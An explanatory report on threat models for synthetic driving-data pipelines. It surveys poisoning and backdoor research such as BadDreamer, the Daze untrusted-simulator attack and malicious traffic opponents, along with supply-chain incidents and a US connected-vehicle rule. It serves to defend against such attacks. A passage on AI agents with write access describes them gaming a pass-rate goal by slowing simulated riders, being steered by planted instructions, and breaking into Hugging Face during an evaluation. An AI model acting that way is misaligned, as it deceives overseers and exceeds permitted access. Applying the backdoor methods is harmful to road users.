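# Security threat models for synthetic data pipelines in autonomous vehicle development

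## How synthetic driving data is made and used

Synthetic driving data consists of sensor readings, traffic behaviour and labels that software generates, rather than recordings from real drives. Developers of self-driving vehicles use it to train their systems and to test them before release. A synthetic data pipeline turns source material (recorded drives, maps, 3D models) into labelled data. A threat model for such a pipeline sets out who could interfere with it, at what point, with what access, and what they could achieve.

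Developers want synthetic data because dangerous events are rare. Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving truck company Waabi, calculates in *Simulator realism* (2025) that a fleet of a thousand trucks might meet one fatal accident in a year of driving, because human drivers have one roughly every 100 million miles and a truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year. Developers also cannot ethically stage a fatal accident.

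### From a recorded drive to a labelled file

Suppose a developer's test car brakes late on an unlit street for an oncoming delivery rider. The engineers have one recording of this and want several hundred variations.

Developers start from a source log, which contains data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), along with the car's position and movement. They add a high-definition map of the lanes, kerbs and signals, and a 3D model of a rider, which is a textured surface mesh. A machine-readable scenario file combines these pieces by describing the road, the traffic and the events, including where the rider starts, how fast the rider moves and what time of night it is. Changing a few values produces a faster rider or a wet road, so a single file can be used to generate many thousands of frames.

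At each time step, the simulator moves every road user and computes what each virtual sensor would record. For an ordinary lidar, distance is the speed of light multiplied by the pulse's travel time, divided by two. Phadke, Dipto and Rana (2025) built a small pipeline of this kind in *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments*. They assembled a city scene from imported meshes and stock models in CoppeliaSim, a robotics simulator. They mounted a 3D scanner on the virtual car's roof and a camera and a 2D scanner at the front, and wrote scripts to capture and store the data.

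Labelling takes almost no extra work at this point, because the program already holds the rider's coordinates and can attach "rider, 22 metres ahead" to the frame without anyone looking at the picture. A scene from a generative model is harder to label, because no exact list of coordinates lies behind the pixels. Developers can reuse the layout they asked for as the label and hope the model followed it, or they can run a second model over the result. NVIDIA offers a tool that labels raw driving clips without human annotation. Its last step uses a vision-language model chosen by the developer, either a hosted service or a local copy (NVIDIA, 2026).

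The way driving data is stored can affect the accuracy of the finished scene. Phadke and colleagues keep each frame's laser points in one file and the car's position and orientation in another. A later script uses the position to shift the points into a common map and merges thousands of frames. It treats the positions as exact, so if they drift, the merged scene fills with misaligned "ghost" objects, even when every individual scan was sound. The rider scenes then go into a training set or into a test suite that the driving system has to pass.

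### Three ways of making the data

The oldest method is the hand-built simulator, in which people model the streets, vehicles and sensors explicitly. CARLA is the best-known open-source example for driving, and NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* reports that 150,000 developers use it. A company that uses CARLA takes in outside code and data: the simulator itself, meshes from asset libraries, road descriptions, scenario files, and any add-ons its engineers install. One such add-on is NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, a model that changes the weather, lighting and terrain of an existing scene.

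A second method rebuilds a real place from a recorded drive. Software adjusts a 3D representation until the images rendered from it match the recorded ones. Engineers can then delete or move a rider, or send the car down a different lane. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes this as a way to turn driving logs into environments for rare scenarios. The recordings are often the company's own, but the reconstruction software, and even the reconstructed scenes, may come from a supplier. NVIDIA distributes more than 1,500 such scenes of about 20 seconds, each with a road map in the standard OpenDRIVE format and a surface mesh.

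Reconstruction can only draw on what the car recorded, so the simulated images degrade when the simulated route strays too far from the original. This is the main argument for the third method, the generator, which is a learned model that produces images, video, sensor data or traffic behaviour. A world model is a generator that uses past observations, and often the vehicle's actions, to predict how a driving scene will develop. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced one in February that outputs both camera and lidar data. Its engineers control it through driving inputs, the layout of the road and other road users, and written prompts. The delivery rider would be specified in the layout, and "night" in the prompt.

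World models also draw on the widest range of data. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that had already been trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo presents this as the advantage over models trained only on a company's own driving, and it probably is one, since a fleet rarely encounters unusual things such as elephants. The simulations therefore depend partly on footage that no Waymo vehicle recorded. The same model can convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have registered. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), from the British developer Wayve, lists different inputs for its model, including the car's motion, other road users, environmental factors, road semantics and numerical summaries from a separate driving model.

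In practice, the three methods supply data to one another. Real logs contain few examples of bad driving, so Yang, Chitta and colleagues trained their world model, ReSim, on human demonstrations plus hazardous driving collected in a simulator such as CARLA. A flaw in a hand-built simulator could in principle reach a world model through this training data, and someone auditing only the world model's code would have no reason to look for it.

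### Who relies on it now

Waymo gives the largest figures. Its automated reviewer of driving behaviour, the Critic, examines millions of road miles a week and "tens of billions in simulation", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It is unclear whether the second figure is also weekly. Even if it is a running total, simulated miles would outnumber real driverless ones by roughly a hundred to one. Waymo insists on closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, because traffic in a replayed recording does not. Waymo also states in the article that there is "no substitute" for fully autonomous miles on real roads. These two positions are compatible, but they make it hard to say how much any release decision depends on simulation.

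Waabi relies more heavily on simulation. Waabi's *Intelligence in motion* says that its simulator, Waabi World, "trains and tests" the company's driving models. The simulator can also overlay virtual traffic on a real truck's sensors while the truck drives on a real road. Waabi is the only one of these developers to publish a headline realism score, 99.7%. To calculate it, engineers copy one moment of a recorded drive into the simulator, with all its sensor data, and let the virtual truck drive on from there, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. The score is one minus the average relative distance between the real and simulated paths, times 100. This is more sensible than comparing overall statistics, since two systems can brake equally often for different reasons. But Waabi measured its own product, and the five examples that Urtasun shows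 are lane changes and merges, which are quite different from encountering a rider in the dark.

Wayve has moved its world models towards testing with GAIA-3, which it launched in December 2025 as "purpose-built" for evaluation (James, 2025, *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). The model has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and learned from roughly ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Tesla has published much less. Its main public statement is the abstract of a twelve-minute talk, *Building close-loop simulation with realtime generative modeling*, which Tesla (2025) lists under Patrick Cho, a technical lead. In it, Tesla's engineers describe reproducing real interventions, when a human took over, inside a generated world and fixing them. They also wanted a system efficient enough to run for reinforcement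 learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties for its actions.

NVIDIA matters because it supplies the others. Its list of early users of the Cosmos world models includes Uber, Oxa, Plus AI and the test-data company Parallel Domain, and NVIDIA has also named Waabi. In the company's Alpamayo platform, one product reconstructs real driving clips as 3D scenes, a simulator called AlpaSim runs them, and reinforcement learning in those scenes improves a large driving model, from which developers derive a smaller one for the vehicle. NVIDIA also provides 306,152 real driving clips from 25 countries and two collections of synthetic scenes. Developers had downloaded Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026. That number overstates the exposure of cars now on the road, because NVIDIA warns against treating downloads as production use and expects the first production vehicles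 with models derived from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Training data and test data

The effect of tampering with the rider scenes depends heavily on where they go at the end of the pipeline. The downstream model is the perception, prediction or driving model that learns from the pipeline's output. If someone removes the labels from riders in dark clothing and the scenes go into a training set, this model becomes worse at noticing such riders, which changes how the car drives.

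Someone could also leave the training data clean and alter the test suite, so that the simulated riders move more slowly or show up more brightly than real ones. This would not change the car itself, but it would change the validation evidence, the simulated results that people use to argue that the system is safe enough to release, and so what engineers and managers believe about the car. Urtasun regards producing this evidence as the most demanding use of a simulator, above catching software bugs and finding out where a system fails. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) raised the possibility that regulators will also use simulated driving tests to decide which systems may operate.

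Testing can reveal that a model learned from bad data, but it is less likely to if the same source supplies both the training scenes and the tests, because the tests may contain the same error. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one simulator that both trains the driving software, through reinforcement learning, and tests it before release. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic, which grades the driving, all derive from a single large model. Waymo considers this a strength, and it may well be one for engineering, but corruption in the shared model could affect all three. Waymo has defences that do not depend on simulation, including closed-course tests and real driverless miles. It also runs a separate layer of software on the car that checks each planned path.

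### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers measure them

Poisoning means changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Some poisoning is blunt and makes a model worse at night driving in general. A backdoor is more selective: a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present. The pattern, object or situation that activates it is the trigger. (Altering a test suite is not poisoning in this sense, since no model learns from it.)

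In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) used a delivery rider as the trigger in an experiment on an open-source world model. They trained the model on short front-camera clips, each with four observed frames and four future frames to predict. In a small share of the clips, they added an oncoming rider in a yellow helmet to the observed frames and left the future frames unchanged, with no rider. The model learned to predict that this rider would disappear. A separate driving model, trained only on clean data, used those predictions and usually planned to continue straight ahead.

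The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 2.5% in one run and 5% in another. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. At a poison rate of 5%, the rider vanished from the predicted future in 92.5% of triggered cases, against a baseline of 18.8% for the untampered model. On a stricter count, which required both that the rider vanish and that the driving model keep going, the rates were 86.2% with the backdoor and 12.5% without it.

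A poison rate describes only one dataset. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poisoned generator can produce many bad training examples for other models.

The usual score for the quality of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and record the network's internal features for each. They then compare the two clouds of features by their means μ and covariances Σ:

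FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means the model's output is closer to real data. In the rider experiment, the clean model scored 29.5 and the more heavily poisoned model scored 22.8, so the poisoned model did better by this measure. This is consistent with a backdoor, because Shuai and colleagues used FID to measure ordinary performance, and a backdoor that stays inactive in ordinary scenes does not change the statistics of those scenes.

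In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a correct label. An altered picture of a rider that is still labeled "rider" would qualify, and a reviewer comparing pictures with labels would pass it. The yellow-helmet attack is a borderline case. It left the labels for the car's path unchanged and used real footage for the future frames, but that footage was the wrong continuation for a scene that now had a rider in it. The experiment was also narrow. It tested one open-source system with one trigger, and it measured planned paths, not collisions in a scene that reacts to the car.

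### Tampering and ordinary error

Simulators make errors even when no one has tampered with them. Phadke and colleagues list missing sensor noise, simplified textures and absent weather among the common weaknesses of synthetic lidar data. Waabi researchers acknowledged that *UniSim*, their 2023 reconstruction system, did not model lighting, which is a problem for night scenes. Urtasun also points to errors in the behaviour of other road users, the computer's response time and the vehicle's mechanics, such as gear shifts, and notes that small deviations compound as a scene runs. World models sometimes drop a rider from the scene even without tampering, as the 18.8% figure above shows.

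A rider missing from one generated scene could be the result of a bug or an attack, and the symptom alone rarely shows which. Selectivity is a better clue. Ordinary errors tend to occur under certain physical or technical conditions, such as darkness, distance from the recorded route or the length of the scene, and to affect whatever happens to be there. A backdoor responds to a pattern the attacker chose. When Shuai and colleagues replaced their trigger with a rider in blue, the rate at which the poisoned model erased the rider fell from 92.5% to 34.2%, and a yellow bicycle gave 39.9%. A fault in a simulator's lighting would not plausibly single out one kind of rider like that. The distinction is imperfect, since both of those rates are still well above the clean model's 18.8%, and an attacker who knows the simulator's usual faults could choose a change that resembles one.

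A rider missing from the data is dangerous whether the cause is a bug or deliberate tampering, and the first repair may be the same. A bug stays fixed unless somebody reintroduces it, but an attacker who still has access can look at the new check and try something else.

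## Who might tamper, and what access they would need

*Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Tian and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to poison a model that generates synthetic driving data. A malicious employee, or a spy working for a competitor, could add or replace training examples, especially at a company that keeps taking in new data from outside. Outside attackers could break into the company's training system, or the cloud servers it rents, and change the data there. They could also train a poisoned model themselves and release it publicly, hoping that a developer will build on it.

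For the public-model route, Ding and colleagues had in mind a startup, short of money or technical support, that downloads a recent public model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the startup's own data. In their tests, fine-tuning did not fully remove the hidden behaviour. Large companies now build on other companies' models too, as Waymo did with Google DeepMind's. A model from a known supplier is less risky than an anonymous upload, but it still retains what it learned before the developer received it.

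All of these routes end at a generator's training data. A security team's list also needs to cover tampering with the simulator, the maps, the 3D models and the test results, including by a developer that cheats on its own tests.

### Finding the points of entry

The team can build that list by following a single scene through the pipeline. At each point where the pipeline accepts input from outside the team's control, the team identifies who can add, replace or delete that input. A map from another department counts as outside input because the team cannot see who edited it.

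In the night scene with the delivery rider, the recorded drive comes from a test car through an upload service, the lanes and kerbs from a mapping company, and the rider's mesh from an asset library where strangers can publish. The simulator pulls in Python packages whenever someone rebuilds it, and the generator that turns day into night starts from pretrained weights, the numbers a model learned in earlier training. If a hosted vision-language model labels the frames, the outside company that runs it may be able to change it without notice. The finished files sit in storage until a training run or a test suite reads them. Test results go into a database that managers consult before they approve a release.

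Write access to storage often extends beyond the people in the staff directory to build scripts, service accounts and old access tokens that nobody remembered to cancel. A team that lists only people will miss these.

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) is a useful cross-check. It divides the supply chain into open-source libraries, commercial modules such as mapping services, in-house code, build and test systems, update mechanisms, and operational services, including cloud simulation. It also cites a survey that catalogued 107 ways to attack software while people write, build or distribute it, and linked them to 94 real incidents. The cross-check works well for code, but the team has to add meshes, scenario files and labels itself.

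Published catalogues of attacks on self-driving cars are of limited help in identifying who might tamper with a synthetic data pipeline. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers 21 papers, narrowed from 9,748 search results. It defines a system-level attack as one that manipulates the environment in which the vehicle operates. It mentions poisoning as an attack on a single model, but its definition excludes editing files in a data store. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) reviews 237 papers and sorts attacks by whether they target the data, the training or the model in use. That scheme can include pipeline tampering and shows when an attack happens, but a team still has to work out who could carry it out.

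### Five levels of access

The points of entry run roughly from the open internet inwards to the release decision. An attacker's costs are hard to quantify because they depend mostly on what the attacker can already access.

At the outermost level, an attacker publishes to a public source. Anyone with a free account can upload a mesh, a dataset, a software package or a model. The attacker needs to know what developers look for and make something good enough for them to use. Making a mesh might take days, while training a convincing generator takes a lot of computing power. The main obstacle is that the attacker cannot choose who downloads the item or how much of it ends up in a training set, whereas Shuai and colleagues could set the poison rate in their rider experiment. Many developers also scan downloads or keep private copies of approved ones.

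Haque and colleagues cite an analysis that found 4,669 malicious files in packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Of the flagged packages, 75% had reached end users' projects. The malicious code commonly stole passwords and ran commands. Neither behaviour is itself data poisoning, but a stolen password can give an attacker on the public internet direct access to a company's storage.

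An attacker who works through a supplier can target a specific customer. A company that sells maps, labels, 3D models, pretrained weights or a traffic model knows its customer and the required formats, and often knows how the customer will use the product. The customer also expects each delivery to differ from the last, so a change is not suspicious in itself. A supplier's employee could tamper with little effort, though at the risk of getting caught. An outsider would have to break into the supplier or spend a long time building a credible business. Contracts and acceptance tests make tampering harder, but they work better for some products than others. Labels are easier to check than pretrained weights, because a customer can compare a sample of labels with the images, whereas nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights.

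An attacker with write access to internal storage can change the rider scenes after they have passed inspection and set the poison rate directly. The attacker needs valid credentials and some understanding of how the files and labels fit together, both of which a data engineer already has. An outsider may need weeks of skilled work to get in, or may buy a stolen password. Narrow permissions, access logs, and storage that keeps old versions of overwritten files make tampering harder to carry out or hide.

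A change to the simulator's code affects every scene it produces from then on. The data files look normal because the company's own software made them in the usual way. The attacker has to be a competent programmer who knows the simulator well enough to make the change look like an ordinary fix. Code review is the main barrier, but an attacker can get around it by tampering with the build system, which turns reviewed source code into the program that runs.

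Editing results requires the innermost level of access but the least technical skill. Someone could change a failed test to a pass, relax the threshold, or leave bad runs out of the summary. The main obstacle is other people, such as a reviewer who asks for the raw logs or a second team that reruns the tests. Carmakers have falsified certification tests before.

The attackers are ordered by how close they are to the release decision, which indicates little about how difficult an attack would be or how much damage it could do. A manager who can edit results may be unable to change the simulator's code. Tampering with a published package can do more harm than tampering with a storage account if enough teams install the package. It therefore makes sense to record where each attacker would start and how far they could get from there.

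### Placing the attackers

The table applies this to seven kinds of attacker. The entries are judgements about a typical developer, so a team should change them to fit its own systems.

| Attacker | Probable starting point | How far they could get | Likely aim | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals | Public source, or a stolen password | Internal storage | Ransom, data to sell, free computing power | Poisoning a driving model earns no obvious money |
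| Competitors | A recruited or planted employee | Internal storage | Copying data, delaying a rival | Legal risk; theft pays better than sabotage |
| State-backed groups | A supplier, a public package or a direct break-in | Simulator code | Spying, or sabotage held in reserve | Little, apart from the fear of exposing a valuable foothold |
| Suppliers and their staff | Supplied component | Any data made with that component | Hiding poor work, a grudge, government pressure | Acceptance tests and loss of the contract |
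| Insiders | Internal storage or simulator code | Results | Grudge, career, bribe or threat | Logs, code review, split responsibilities |
| The developer itself | Every level | Results | Passing a test or meeting a launch date | Outside audits, regulators, whistleblowers |
| AI agents with write access | Whatever their permissions allow | Further, if they find a flaw | Finishing a task by a forbidden shortcut, or serving whoever has misled them | Narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring |

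The developer belongs in the table because most security tools are built for cases where the company is the victim. Access logs and code review protect a company from a rogue employee, but they do much less when the people who own the logs want the tests to pass. Anyone outside the company who relies on the validation evidence has to consider the developer a possible attacker, even though the company's own security team will probably leave it out.

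An AI agent with write access resembles an insider because it works with real permissions inside the network, but it can do damage without a grudge or a bribe. If engineers ask an agent to raise the share of rider scenes that the car passes, it might improve the driving model, or it might make the scenes easier by slowing the riders down. An outsider could try to steer the agent by planting instructions in a file that it will read. Agents can also exceed the access they start with. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

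### What has already happened

The clearest case of an insider comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*, but the dismissal became widely known only in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. The South China Morning Post reported that the intern worked on advertising technology and that ByteDance reported the misconduct to industry associations and the intern's university.

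The details are less certain. Social media posts described a trainee injecting code and altering parameters on a cluster of processors. Lv wrote in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the company had confirmed the use of malicious code, but Fortune and the South China Morning Post attributed that detail to the posts. ByteDance, which had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, rejected reports that the intern had disrupted 8,000 processors and said that its commercial projects, online operations and large language models were unaffected. Even by the company's account, a junior employee was able to sabotage model training. The reports contain no evidence that a model learned a hidden behaviour.

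The attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, combined several levels of access. The attacker got in through a previously reported weakness in the project's automated build scripts and published four malicious versions on PyPI between December 4 and 7, 2024. The first contained code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, and the library had almost 60 million downloads at the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*.

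PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker compromised the first two versions by tampering with a cache, a store of temporary files that the build process reuses. The malicious code entered during the build, so someone reading the project's source code would probably not have seen it. For the last two versions, the attacker used an old access token that the project had never cancelled. PyPI's investigators could tell the two rounds apart because only the first came with records showing that the project's own build process had published the packages. Those records did not make the first two packages safe, since the build process was itself compromised.

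The first compromised Ultralytics version stayed online for about twelve hours and the second for about one, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). A team that always used the newest version and rebuilt its perception software during those hours would have run the attacker's code inside its own network. The attacker seems to have wanted free computing power, but someone else could have used the same access to change labels.

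PyPI also advises projects not to let contributors add binary or other opaque files, because reviewers cannot easily read them. It cites the backdoor that an attacker hid in a binary archive in xz-utils, a compression tool. A synthetic data team can hardly follow this advice, because it works with textured meshes, laser scans, reconstructed scenes and model weights, which a person cannot check by reading.

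Model-sharing sites have a similar problem. Some model file formats can run code when someone loads the file, and security researchers have found malicious examples on Hugging Face. Lv mentions an online rumour that the ByteDance intern used malware connected with the site, but ByteDance does not appear to have confirmed it. Malicious files like these attack the computer that opens them. A scanner that looks for hidden code won't detect a poisoned model if the file itself is clean, because the harmful part is in what the model has learned.

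The standard precedent for state-backed groups is the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) recounts how Russian intelligence officers used one of the company's software updates to deliver malware to its customers. The operation lasted two years and affected more than 18,000 users, including over 100 companies and nine US government agencies. Few criminals would wait that long to profit. The attackers reached their targets through a trusted supplier, and they could use a simulator vendor's updates in the same way.

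None of these incidents involved a driving simulator or a generator of driving data. The evidence that someone could poison one comes from experiments such as those of Ding and colleagues and Shuai and colleagues. Real cases would also be harder to notice than a cryptocurrency miner, which uses a lot of processing power, because a poisoned generator can work normally until its trigger appears. The public record may therefore miss such tampering, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

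### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

A federal rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, addresses one of these attackers. Chinese and Russian companies have to cooperate with their countries' security services, and the bureau fears that those services could use a supplier to reach American vehicles. It specifically names the theft of sensitive data and the remote manipulation of cars as dangers.

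The rule bars manufacturers from knowingly importing or selling connected vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software restrictions have applied since March 17, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). Older software is exempt as long as no such company alters it after that date. To get an exception, a manufacturer must apply and propose safeguards. Bea reported on December 1, in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026), that Ford has applied for one to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, which has software installed in China.

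On a plain reading, the rule does not cover simulation tools or training data. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) limits "covered software" to components "executed by the primary processing unit or units" of a system that directly enables connectivity or automated driving in the vehicle. A simulator runs on a developer's workstations or in a data centre, and a file of labelled scenes is not software. When one commenter asked for sourcing requirements on the cloud systems behind automated driving, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that cloud infrastructure was out of scope, though it might consider the area later.

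The downstream model does run in the car, so the rule applies if a Chinese company trains it. The bureau also refused to exempt systems with only a small share of Chinese code, so one Chinese component brings the whole driving system under the prohibition.

It is less clear whether the rule applies when an American company trains its own model on scenes from a Chinese generator. The rule covers software that a Chinese company has "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied". Providing training data arguably helps to develop the model, but the definition of covered software does not mention training data, and the generator's maker has put no code in the car. The bureau gives advisory opinions on specific transactions, and a company in this position would be wise to ask for one.

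The rule exempts open-source software, but the bureau explains that a neural network does not qualify if its makers withhold part of the source code or training data. A Chinese driving model with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data could therefore be prohibited if a manufacturer installed it in a car. The rule would apparently still allow the same model to run on a server and generate rider scenes for training an American model.

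Testing connected vehicles and their connectivity hardware may count as part of designing, developing, manufacturing or supplying them, according to official guidance described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*. It is unclear whether this extends to running a driving model through a simulator. If it does, a Chinese company that produces validation evidence for an American carmaker could bring the carmaker's software under the connected vehicles rule.

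Several other exclusions limit how well the rule protects a data pipeline. It does not apply to vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds, which excludes heavy self-driving trucks, although the bureau said in January 2025 that it planned a separate rule for commercial vehicles. It also excludes the hardware of automated driving systems, including lidar, despite requests to include it. A Chinese scanner may therefore record the source logs from which a developer builds its scenes. Under the rule, an employee's citizenship alone does not make software Chinese or Russian, which is reasonable but means that the rule does not protect against insiders.

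*US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that proposed legislation would tighten ownership limits by setting thresholds for Chinese shareholdings, which could affect carmakers based outside China. Stricter limits would change who may sell cars, but would not by themselves bring a simulator or a dataset under the rule.

The paperwork requirements may be the most useful part for a pipeline team. At least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year, manufacturers must certify where their covered software came from. They must also keep documents that identify the author, time, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition. The requirement doesn't cover a rider mesh, a label set or a generator's weights, but a company that already keeps such records for its code could extend them to its data.

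## What tampering with a simulator or its inputs can do

Some developers, including Waymo, train driving software by reinforcement learning inside a simulator. The software chooses an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. An attacker who controls the simulator can therefore change the results being scored without altering the reward function.

### Simulator code

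In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this control to plant backdoors. Their attack, Daze, assumes a malicious developer who builds an accurate simulator, hides extra logic in it and publishes it. The simulator receives actions and returns observations, but it never receives the reward and cannot change it.

The attacker picks a trigger and a target action, such as "accelerate". On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't execute it. Instead, it returns the same scene without the trigger and lets the learner choose again, so choosing the target action carries no penalty. If the learner chooses any other action, the simulator executes random actions in place of the learner's for a while. This lasts longer the further the learner's choice was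 from the target action.

The developer's own reward function then reinforces the behavior the attacker wants. A car that steers and brakes at random soon leaves its lane or hits something, and the reward function correctly gives it a low score. The learner scores better when it accelerates at the sight of the trigger. Training never includes the crash that accelerating might cause, because the simulator skips that step, but a real vehicle would carry out the command.

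The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim is training for, because random behaviour is bad at nearly everything people train machines to do. Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of the best strategy. They then prove that the best policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and that this policy is also the best one for the original task. The backdoor therefore gives the learner no reason to drive worse when the trigger is absent. The assumption can fail when every choice is equally good, for example between two routes of the same length, but the attack should still work if random actions do harm a few steps later.

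Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the experiments matter more than the proofs. When the trigger appeared in 1% of simulation steps, the attack success rate was between 92.4% and 98.5% on three standard simulated control tasks. When it appeared in 0.3% of steps, the rate was between 97.6% and 99.9% on four Atari games. Scores without the trigger mostly stayed close to those of untampered agents. However, the success rate fell to 74.1% in the game Breakout with a different learning algorithm, and to between 25% and 40% in one of the control tasks when the researchers made the spells of random actions much shorter.

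The test closest to driving used two small wheeled robots at a model intersection. One robot had to let the other cross first, using only low-resolution images from a depth camera. Rathbun and colleagues trained it in a simulated copy of the room. With triggers in 1% of steps and random actions in another 2.3%, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time in simulation. Without the trigger, the robot scored 226.7 on average, compared with 238.4 for a clean robot. An older attack that directly changes the rewards succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the average score without the trigger fell to 158.6, which a developer would probably notice.

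The researchers then put the trained policy on the real robot and hung a small foam shape in its view as the trigger. The robot waited and crossed safely when the shape was absent, but when it was present, the robot began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The evidence for this test is videos and speed recordings from individual runs, and the 92.3% figure does not apply to it.

Daze therefore works in simulation and, in at least some runs, on small robots doing a driving-like task. It has not been shown to work on a full-size car trained in a simulator such as CARLA, but the argument that it would is fairly strong because the method makes so few assumptions about the task. However, a car may have protections that the robots lacked, such as Waymo's onboard check of planned paths.

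Finding the hidden logic could be hard. Developers often add noise to observations and actions during training so that the software can cope with imperfect sensors and motors. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise the trigger and the random actions as this noise, but they did not test whether reviewers would be fooled. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect. This is sensible, but malicious code can still enter during the build, as it did with Ultralytics. Replaying the same commands in a trusted copy of the simulator might reveal the tampering.

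Daze only affects software that learns by acting. A perception model learns from finished frames and issues no commands for the simulator to ignore. To poison one, an attacker with access to the simulator's code would have to change the frames or labels as the simulator produces them.

### Simulated traffic

A developer who trains a driving policy in reactive traffic also needs policies for the other road users, and may download them. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied what a malicious policy of this kind can do if it cannot access the learner's code, observations or rewards, and can influence the learner only through its own moves.

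The researchers used competitive video games. Their malicious opponent combines a policy that plays to win, another that loses as quickly as possible, and a detector that infers the learner's last move from changes on the screen. The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally makes a short sequence of moves that serves as the trigger, then checks the learner's response. If the learner happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent switches to the losing policy for a while. This raises the learner's score, so the learner comes to associate that response with success. The attack rewards obedience rather than punishing disobedience as Daze does, but in both cases the developer's reward function works as intended.

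With triggers injected at a rate of 3%, the attack's highest success rate was 91.3%, against a network with memory in Boxing. A simpler network trained with the same algorithm in the same game responded to only 35.0% of triggers. Success rates ranged from 31.4% to 48.0% in Pong and from 53.4% to 84.4% in Surround, a game in which players try to trap each other. The most vulnerable Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the match performing the trigger.

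Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to spot during training, a claim that is more convincing at low injection rates. In Pong, a simple network trained at a 3% injection rate scored 15.3 against an opponent that never used the trigger, while a cleanly trained network scored 18.9. A developer with a clean run for comparison could notice that gap. The backdoor was difficult to remove. After 128,000 further training steps against normal opponents, one Surround agent still responded to 69.5% of triggers, down from 83.2%.

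These games are zero-sum, so an opponent can reward the learner simply by losing. Traffic is not zero-sum, but a simulated car can still help the learner by giving way or hinder it by blocking a lane. The researchers also tested a four-player game in which the malicious policy was the learner's teammate and punished it for failing to respond, with a success rate of 41.7%. Driving resembles this version more closely, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Heavy traffic would dilute a single car's influence, although a downloaded traffic policy might control every car in the scene.

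The attack's application to driving, then, is only argued, not demonstrated. If it did transfer, the trigger would be a way of moving rather than an object. A simulated car might hesitate in a particular way and open a gap whenever the learner braked hard. On a real road, anyone who copied the hesitation could then make the vehicle brake. In the current version of the attack, the malicious policy must track its own score and switch between behaviours, which takes more than an ordinary neural network. A developer could therefore make the attack harder to hide by accepting only plain network weights and supplying the surrounding code.

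### 3D models and reconstructed scenes

Altering a mesh affects every scene that contains it, whereas altering a photograph affects one training example. *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) makes this point about malicious 3D objects, which people can reuse in any number of virtual worlds. For example, a single uploaded model of a delivery rider with a patch on the jacket could appear in several hundred night scenes.

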